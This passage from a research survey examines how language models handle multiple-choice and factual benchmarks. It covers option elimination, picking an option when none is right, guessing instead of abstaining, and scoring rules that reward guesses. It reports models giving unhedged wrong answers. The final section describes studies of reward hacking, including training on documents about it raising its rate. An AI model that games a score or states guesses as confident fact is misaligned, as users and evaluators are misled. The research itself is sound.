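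The two experiments measure different things, so these results can be consistent with the finding that reasoning models exploit options most. Eltahir and colleagues had models answer directly, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, which leaves little room to substitute options into a problem. A model that can check options one by one could also check 20 of them. Their results suggest that strong models depend little on elimination in reading tests, but are weaker evidence about working backwards in mathematics.

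Sometimes the options make reasoning worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on questions about what one character believes another believes. Removing the options substantially improved the accuracy of reasoning models, which had been searching for reasons to support an option instead of following the story. But removing them lowered the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with reasoning switched off from 55.7% to 51.0%.

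### Checking candidates as a skill

Some of what E counts as exploitation is sound reasoning. A person who substitutes 7 into an equation and finds that both sides equal 14 has proved that 7 is a solution. Engineers comparing designs and doctors working through possible diagnoses also test candidates that someone else has supplied. Balepur and colleagues (2025) likewise compare models that rule out options with facts, such as that spiders don't eat grass, to students making informed guesses from partial knowledge.

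The score becomes a problem when someone uses it to predict how a model will do without a list of options. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered 150 questions about the day's news, once with five options and once without. Without the options, accuracy fell by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Guessing accounts for some of the drop, but people who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually supply five possible answers, so the lower scores are a better guide to ordinary use.

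## Choosing an option when none is right

Multiple-choice questions in exam text almost always list a right answer. The key gives a letter for every item, many exam papers state that exactly one option is correct, and worked explanations end by naming it. Few questions offer "none of the above". In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found it in 352 of 14,042 MMLU questions, about 2.5%. A model trained on such text could learn that one option is always right, just as it learns that the answer is a letter.

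Elimination depends on this assumption, because ruling out three options proves the fourth only if one of the four is right. This invented item breaks it:

> What is 47 + 38?
> A. 75  B. 83  C. 86  D. 95

The sum is 85, which isn't among the options. Someone who adds the numbers can say so, unless they expect one of the options to be right. In that case they have to choose one, and the choice depends on their tactic. Picking the nearest value gives C. Checking the last digit, which must be 5, leaves A and D, and a pupil who forgets to carry the one gets A. Under letter scoring, a model can't reject the list.

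### "None of the above" as the right answer

Tam and colleagues gave 28 models three versions of MMLU questions: the original, one with "None of the above" in place of the right answer, and one with it in place of a wrong answer. The models reasoned step by step before choosing.

| Model | Original | "None" is right | "None" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
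| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

The average score fell by more than half when "none" was the correct option and much less when it was incorrect, so merely including the phrase did not cause most of the drop. When "none" was correct, Claude 3 Haiku scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, which means it was avoiding the option.

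People also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions. That 19.6-point drop is about half the models' drop, though the students answered different questions.

The models' loss in business ethics was more than three times their loss in college mathematics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and look for it among the options, but the right option in an ethics question is often just the best of the four, so removing it makes another option the best. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models generally choose the best option available. Most of the models it tested failed to pick "none of the above" even after solved examples in which it was the answer.

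Choosing the next-best option is sometimes reasonable. If "a fetus" is removed from the options in a question about stages of development, "an embryo" is a fair second choice. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o screen out such questions, but it agreed with human judgement on only 72.4% of a 200-question sample, so some probably remained. Other choices are harder to defend. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), when "None of the Above" was correct, the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose it 3.2% of the time and chose a well-known name 67.5% of the time.

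Medical questions give similar results. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer in 100 exam-style questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54, while Llama-3.3-70B went from 55 to 29.

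Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns, since the clinical reasoning should be the same in both versions. But the altered question is also harder, because choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option, whereas the original only requires finding the best one. The study also had no version in which "none" was a wrong option, so a model biased toward that answer would have scored well.

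Training can change how willing a model is to choose "none". Tam and colleagues used preference training on altered MMLU questions, which raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was right but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model choosing "none" more readily, although the average of the two scores still rose by about 10 points. The result also gives reason to doubt that exam text must teach models to avoid "none", since exam questions can teach the opposite if "none" is the correct answer often enough.

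### Two wrong options and an instruction to choose

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple sums, each with two wrong answers and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". They counted a response as a success if the model pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer. They warned the model in one condition that the answer might be missing, gave no hint in another, and told it to choose exactly one option in a third. The last column of the table gives accuracy on sums with one right option.

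| Model | Warned | No hint | Told to choose | Ordinary sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after post-training | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do the sums, but it rejected both options only after a warning. GPT-4o almost never rejected both, even with a warning. In a related test, the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still always picked one, while Llama 3.1 405B and the base Qwen model always refused. A noun can't be the nearest answer to a sum, so GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were following the instruction.

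The base Qwen model still rejected bad options after pretraining on whatever exam text its data included, and post-training made it worse at this. In the DeepSeekMath family, success without a hint fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning, then rose to 100% after preference training, so post-training can also restore the behaviour. However, the base models may score high partly because they understand instructions less well. A model that ignores "solely A or B" and writes out the sum counts as a success, even if it didn't notice that the options were wrong.

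Góral and colleagues also tested 50 people on 30 sums, three of which had no right option. The instructions told them to choose A or B, but they typed their answers into a text field and could write anything. They averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary sums, but 14 caught none of the three trick questions, and only eight got all 30 right. People who can add also pick a wrong option when told to choose, so this behaviour doesn't have to come from training on exam text.

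### Obedience, recognition and inability

A model can fail these tests because it obeys the prompt, because it relies on recognising the right option, or because it can't solve the problem. Góral and colleagues isolated the first cause by deleting "Respond solely with A or B" from the prompt, which raised the success rate without a hint from 9% to 84%. The sums were the same, so the model's arithmetic could not explain the difference.

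In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) made the best attempt to rule out that models choose a wrong option because they can't solve the question. They had each model answer 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro three times. Then they removed the right option and let the model choose from the other nine or reply "ABSTAIN". Their main measure uses only questions that the model had answered correctly all three times. They had also discarded 119 questions with faulty keys or a second defensible answer, such as 15:60 alongside 1:4.

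Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned four points, a wrong answer lost one and abstaining scored zero. One of three instructions followed. The table shows how often models chose a wrong option on questions they had reliably solved.

| Model | Maximise your expected score | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
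| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Explicitly telling models they could reject all the options helped every model and cut Gemini's errors by more than two thirds. Telling them to abstain when unsure helped much less, perhaps because a model that has just calculated the answer is confident in it.

Changing the penalty made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini's error rate, which stayed at about 13% for penalties of half a point, one point and two points. If a model assigns an option probability p of being right and the penalty is w points, choosing it gains points on average when 4p − w(1 − p) > 0, or p > w/(4 + w). The break-even probability is therefore 0.11 for a half-point penalty, 0.2 for one point and 0.33 for two. A model that was uncertain and took the penalty into account should abstain more often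 as the penalty rises.

Some models' written reasoning shows how they chose an option instead of abstaining. GPT-5-mini worked out that an infinite series adds up to about 1.582, found no such option and chose 1.618 as the closest. On another question, it correctly calculated 3, found that 3 was not listed, recalled that a related problem has the answer 6, and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6". Millman, Bishop and Ebel listed answering as the test writer meant among the skills of test-wiseness, and here it led the model to drop a correct answer. The assumption that one option must be right explains both cases better than inability or the wording of the prompt, since the model had solved both problems and had permission to abstain.

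Recognition is harder to isolate because Kim and Jung's screening shows that a model can pick the right option when it is listed, but not that it could have produced the answer unaided. This matters less in mathematics than in subjects where a model may recognize an answer it could not produce. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of those it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Reliance on recognition could explain the difference, but the question sets also differ in difficulty and number of options.

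A cleaner test would have models answer each question before seeing any options, discard the questions they got wrong, and then show them the options with the right one missing. Raman and colleagues' none-of-the-above conditions came close to this, since some models in them reasoned before seeing the options.

### Models of 2026

The larger recent models in Kim and Jung's study still made this mistake, even when told explicitly that they could abstain. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.4%. GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort and Claude at medium, so longer reasoning might reduce these rates.

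Eltahir and colleagues deleted the answers to two in every five reading questions and compared two ways of letting a model decline to answer. In one version, each question had its own short list of options that included "none of these". In the other, the questions shared one long list, and only the instructions allowed "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 10% of the unanswerable questions in the first version and 17% in the second. The older Qwen3-32B answered 52% and 99%. Listing "none of these" as an option probably helped, but the shared list also made the task harder. With the listed option, Gemini also declined to answer 18% of the questions that did have an answer.

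The newest models do poorly on harder material. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions from research papers about the Arctic, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They then replaced the right answer with another wrong one and measured how much more often models abstained.

| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed |
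|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Across eight models the rise averaged 5 points, and it was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. Astra's high abstention rate mostly reflects how hard the questions were, not caution. With the right answer listed, Astra answered 37% of the questions and, judging by the published scores, got about nine in ten of those right. If it had abstained on the questions it had got right once their answers were removed, it would have answered only about 3% of the altered questions, but it answered 26%.

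These figures may overstate the problem. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic specialist reviewed them, so some altered questions may still have had a defensible answer. "I abstain" is also a less natural way to reject a list than "none of these is correct".

### Several right options

The single-answer assumption can also fail because more than one option is right. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions that each had at least two right options, and told the models so. The best model, o3, chose exactly the right options on 41.8% of the questions. Most models chose too few. Llama 3.1 70B chose about one too few per question, although nearly 90% of its choices were right.

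Xu and colleagues suspect that models learned to choose too few options from training and testing on single-answer questions. When they told three models how many options were right, the average score rose from 33% to 54%. But non-expert humans also chose too few, and found the exact set only 17.9% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose almost exactly the right number on average but still got most sets wrong, so choosing too few can't be its main problem. Exam marking can also encourage short selections directly, as it does for multiple-answer items on the gaokao.

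Some recent systems, called decision models, return a probability for each listed choice instead of text. The probabilities must add up to one, which builds in the assumption that exactly one choice is right. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three of these models lists of five identical copies of a right answer. An even split would give each copy 0.2, but the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions favoured the first copy in 76% to 98% of its answers. When no choice was right, the other two models, Jev and Liquid d1, still answered every time, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. An application that relies on these probabilities could therefore miss right answers and accept wrong ones, even if the model ranks the choices well.

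## Answering instead of abstaining

Test-takers who don't know an answer can guess or leave it blank, and the better choice depends on how the test is marked. A model in a conversation can also hedge its answer or ask what the user meant.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c marks. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

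p − (1 − p)c

marks. This is more than zero when p > c/(1 + c), so that fraction is the confidence at which guessing starts to pay.

On the current SAT, the bar exam and the CET, c is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats a blank. Under the old SAT rule, c was 1/4 and the threshold was 0.2, the same as the chance that a blind guess among five options is right. Ruling out one option raised p to 0.25, and a guess then earned 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0625 marks on average. Ruling out three raised the average to 0.375.

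The gaokao mathematics items with several right options work differently. An invented one:

> If f(x) = x³ − 3x, which statements are true?
> A. f is an odd function.
> B. f has a local maximum at x = 1.
> C. f has three zeros.
> D. f is increasing between −1 and 1.

A and C are true, so both together earn six marks, either alone earns three, and any selection with B or D earns nothing. A candidate who is sure of A, and knows that exactly one other statement is true, is guaranteed three marks for selecting A alone. Adding one of the others at random gives a one-in-three chance of six marks, an average of two, so it is better to stop at A. If the candidate can rule out D, choosing between B and C at random averages three marks, the same as stopping. Adding C raises the expected score only if the candidate thinks it more likely than not to be true. In the formula, the extra option either gains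 or loses three marks, so c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

A candidate who knows only that two statements are true should still choose something. Choosing one option at random earns 1.5 marks on average, and choosing two at random earns 1.

### Errors that come from pretraining

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an influential paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), argues that pretraining makes some of these errors statistically unavoidable and that they persist because of how later tests are scored. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

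For the pretraining argument, they assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then imagine a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if a researcher counts it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

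error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

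The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the statement's weight in the test. If the model rejects valid statements, it gives them too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements below the cut-off, and nearly all of those are false if there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

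Birthdays are hard to guess because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects a name to a date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

For arbitrary facts like these, the hallucination rate of a base model should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This builds on a method from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new from the share of items seen only once so far. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

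error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If s is 20%, N is 100 million, m is 364 and δ is zero, the bound is about 18%. Most country capitals appear many times in training text, so s is close to zero for them and the bound allows a model to make no errors.

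The bound would apply even to a corpus with no exam text, and adding examples of "I don't know" would not remove it. However, the proof suggests one way that exam text could make guessing worse. It includes an idealised, perfectly calibrated model that has memorised every fact in its training data. When asked about a fact that was not in the data, this model abstains only as often as the training distribution does for that question. Otherwise it picks an answer at random, even though it never learned the correct one. Answer keys almost never contain "I don't know", so a corpus with more of them could reduce how often a model abstains. Kalai and colleagues did not test this, and real models differ from the idealised one.

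Models also make errors for reasons other than rare facts. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, probably because it handles tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one.

The argument also applies only to models that stay calibrated in this sense, as base models tend to. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could therefore teach a model to abstain, and the second part of the account addresses why post-training often fails to do so.

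### Scoring that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and would guess one in ten of the rest correctly. If it abstains on the rest, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 but makes 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues say that this scoring keeps models "always in 'test-taking' mode", and that people, by contrast, learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can be worthwhile.

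To see how common this scoring is, they reviewed ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards in June 2025.

| Evaluation | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed tasks) | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
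| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with the key | None |
| MATH, hardest level | Match with the key | None |
| Omni-MATH | Match with the key | None |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Program checks each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench (fixing software) | Code passes tests | None |
| WildBench (real user chats) | Model grades on a 10-point scale | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its scoring guide, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

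Ten evaluations are a small sample, but they include some of the tests that developers report most often. Only half include any multiple-choice questions. A programming test that gives no credit for admitting uncertainty creates the same incentive to guess as an exam, so training guided by such results could encourage guessing even in a model that had never seen an exam question.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the account published in Nature, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The comparison shows that accuracy is an incomplete measure of a model's performance.

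| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, GPT-5-mini scores higher when 16.0 − 20.8c is greater than 20.6 − 76.8c. This happens once c exceeds 0.08, about a third of the old SAT penalty.

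The same comparison is a reason to doubt that scoring rules fully explain how models behave. OpenAI released a model that declined to answer most of these questions, although the best-known benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but neither version of the paper reports an experiment that trains models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

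### A penalty stated in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. A question would state a threshold t, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This is the guessing formula in reverse, since a penalty of c makes the threshold c/(1 + c). A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, 0.75 means 3, and 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

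The later version mainly uses an equivalent rule that may be easier to follow, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. If t is 0.75, it makes sense to answer only when more than 75% confident.

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers. The 2025 paper's examples include India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the SAT. Coaching for such exams presumably teaches students when to leave a question blank, so test-preparation text does not always encourage guessing.

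The proposal adds to this tradition by stating the penalty in the question itself, so that one policy is best for a model whatever the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often will do better when it is high and one that guesses often will do better when it is low, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair. The proposal also calls for adding penalties to the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests, because developers can ignore those tests if the main leaderboards still reward guesses.

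### Objections and replies

Some researchers think no change in scoring could eliminate hallucination. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that for any list of computable models, there is a set of true answers on which every model in the list fails at least once. They also use the halting problem. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever finish running, so any model that tries will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

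OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The proofs that they are inevitable don't refute this. The first counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know". The second only allows the model to answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues have shown that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model that sometimes declines to answer could still avoid ever stating a falsehood. They also agree that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to invent answers.

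A more practical objection is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a model could learn to abstain when a prompt states a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could also measure whether a model recognises that an error about a lift's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym, but evaluators would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

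Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also a crude way to grade conversation. Someone who asks for a birthday may be glad to hear "sometime in autumn", and someone who asks an ambiguous question may be helped most by a clarifying question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the three categories as an improvement on grading without an "I don't know" category.

Better knowledge or web search would reduce the number of questions on which a model has to guess. The model would still have an incentive to guess on the rest, because right-or-wrong grading gives a guess a higher expected score than a blank. Some facts, such as a birthday that was never made public, can't be found by searching.

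### Telling a model the marking rule

Models behave differently when the prompt states the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, first without the rule in the prompt and then with it. The net scores in the table subtract one point for each wrong answer in both cases.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
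|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model's net score rose by 3 to 20 points out of 100 when the prompt stated the penalty. The models also answered more questions when told to guess. The first and third columns imply that Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered when the prompt gave no rule, and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. Claude therefore had the most to gain from an instruction to guess, and its accuracy rose by 9 points when it was given one.

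GPT-5-mini changed even more. When told that there was no penalty, it abstained on 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so the model had been abstaining mostly on questions it could not answer. The prompt also included an instruction to make its best guess, so the effect of the marking rule alone is unknown.

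The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they were too confident to abstain enough when the penalty was high. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better to leave every question blank. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

In Kim and Jung's experiment with missing options, changing the penalty hardly affected GPT-5-mini's error rate. This need not contradict Kalai and colleagues' result, because Kim and Jung's penalties set thresholds only between 0.11 and 0.33, whereas Kalai and colleagues went up to 0.9. A model that gave its chosen option a 50% chance of being right would have had no reason to abstain under any of Kim and Jung's penalties. Many of the mistakes in their experiment also came from assuming that one listed option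 must be right, not from misjudging the risk of a guess.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. With no rule in the prompt, this method lowered accuracy for all four models (from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With one point off for each wrong answer, the method raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21.

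The team reports that the method helps at every stated penalty, including zero. At zero, though, they used a different method, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. The small gains there come from the second attempt, so they are not evidence that abstaining can improve accuracy.

### Scores on a benchmark with a penalty

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a penalty into a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in law, health, software and other fields. The questions ask for short answers such as names, dates and numbers, and offer no options. Before each question, the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, although it does not mention a specific penalty. The main score is

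100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions)

so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Partly right answers and abstentions both count as zero.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the score, since such a program would be useless. None of the models came close to declining everything. One attempted 42% of the questions, and the rest attempted at least 65%.

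They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. The published figures imply these approximate results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but still scored lower, because it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 26% for Haiku. The instruction to abstain when unsure evidently had much less effect on GPT-5 than on Haiku.

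Later figures suggest that models can gain knowledge without becoming more likely to abstain when they lack the answer. The website Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5, a 2026 model that OpenAI has since replaced, with 57% of questions answered correctly and a hallucination rate of 86%. This means it answered about 37% of questions wrongly and scored 20. It scored 30 points higher than GPT-5 because it had more knowledge, but its tendency to answer when it lacked the answer was, if anything, slightly stronger. The site gives hallucination rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and the models ran at different reasoning settings.

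Newer models still vary widely in how often they abstain. On the Arctic questions of Wilcox and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra abstained on most and its ChatGPT 5.6 Sol on almost none. A difference this large is hard to attribute to exam text on the open web, since both models could have learned from it. Choices in later training are a likelier cause, though OpenAI does not publish enough about its data to confirm this.

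### Wrong answers without a hedge

A guess does less harm if the model makes clear that it is guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues measured how often models do this when nobody asks how confident they are. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with a key detail missing. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The right response to the second version is usually to ask which chief the user means.

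| Result | Complete question | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model answered | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Wrong, among answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and answered the rest of the time. They gave 471 answers to incomplete questions, and mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of them.

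Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but a reader could not rely on hedging to tell wrong answers from right ones, because 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong.

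Sadi and colleagues summarise this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more cautiously than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect warning signal would score 1 and a useless one 0.5. The models' wording scored 0.56.

The 75.3% combines the 2.1% of wrong answers that used emphatic words such as "definitely" with another 73.2% that were mostly plain statements. The researchers also put answers with "likely" or "generally" in the second group, so some of them did contain a weak warning. The system prompt asked the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the study included no proprietary models.

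Labelling was also difficult. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on which answers were hedged, and had to reread the definitions and score hedging again. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later review, which used an AI model to flag cases, moved 247 replies to the abstention category.

Sadi and colleagues note that their results fit the prediction that accuracy scoring encourages guessing. The study does not test that explanation, because it compares versions of a question rather than models with different training. A habit learned from exam text would produce the same pattern, since exam candidates usually have to answer the question as printed and cannot ask what it means.

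The result of one accident in the study looks more like an exam habit. Fourteen questions from MMLU referred to a list of options, as in "Which of the following...", but the researchers had not included the list, so even the complete versions could not be answered properly. The five models abstained on nine of the 70 prompts and answered the other 61, getting 56 wrong.

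## Whether exam preparation text causes these habits

Exam text could teach a model to recognise the multiple-choice format, use the options as clues, pick one when none is right, and answer when it should abstain. Later training could teach the same behaviour, and some of it may come from how researchers word and score their tests. All three explanations can be partly true, and the mix may differ between habits.

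### Three explanations and what they predict

Each explanation makes different predictions about how models behave.

| Source of the habits | Base models | Reasoning models | Models told that a blank costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam text in pretraining | Have the habits, and more exam text makes them stronger | Have them about as much as other models with the same pretraining | Keep answering |
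| Post-training that rewards right answers and a confident tone | Have them less than the assistants built from them | Have them most | Keep answering |
| The prompt or scoring rule | Have them when the test leaves no way to abstain | Behave like other models | Abstain when unsure |

The last column can separate the effect of the prompt from the effects of training, but it can't separate pretraining from post-training. The prediction for exam text is also less definite there, because coaching for exams with a guessing penalty teaches students when to leave a blank. The column for base models is hard to interpret because a base model may not follow instructions, so it can fail to write "I don't know" without having any habit of guessing.

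For some tests the scoring rule is a complete explanation, since letter scoring leaves a model no way to abstain.

### Learning a behaviour from a description

Advice such as "never leave a blank" describes a behaviour without showing it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested whether a model can act on such descriptions in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3 on statements about seven invented chatbots. One statement was that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training text included no examples of its answers. They then gave the model an English question addressed to Pangolin and checked whether the reply was in German.

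Models were much better at recalling the descriptions than at acting on them. When the training text repeated each description 300 times in the same words, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time. An untrained model did so 2% of the time, and the team attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings, the rate rose to 17%. In a harder version, the question named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine facts from two documents. The best model succeeded 9% of the time.

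A further experiment suggests how advice and post-training could work together. Berglund's team used reinforcement learning to reward a small Llama model for cheerful film reviews, and made the reward ten times as large for replying in German. The prompt mentioned Pangolin but not German. Models trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time, while those trained without them never found the larger reward. Exam advice could similarly make a model more likely to try a tactic, which post-training would then reinforce.

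Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, is closer to exam tactics. In the 2025 paper *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated one set of documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and another describing it as never doing so. Both sets used similar keywords and discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second.

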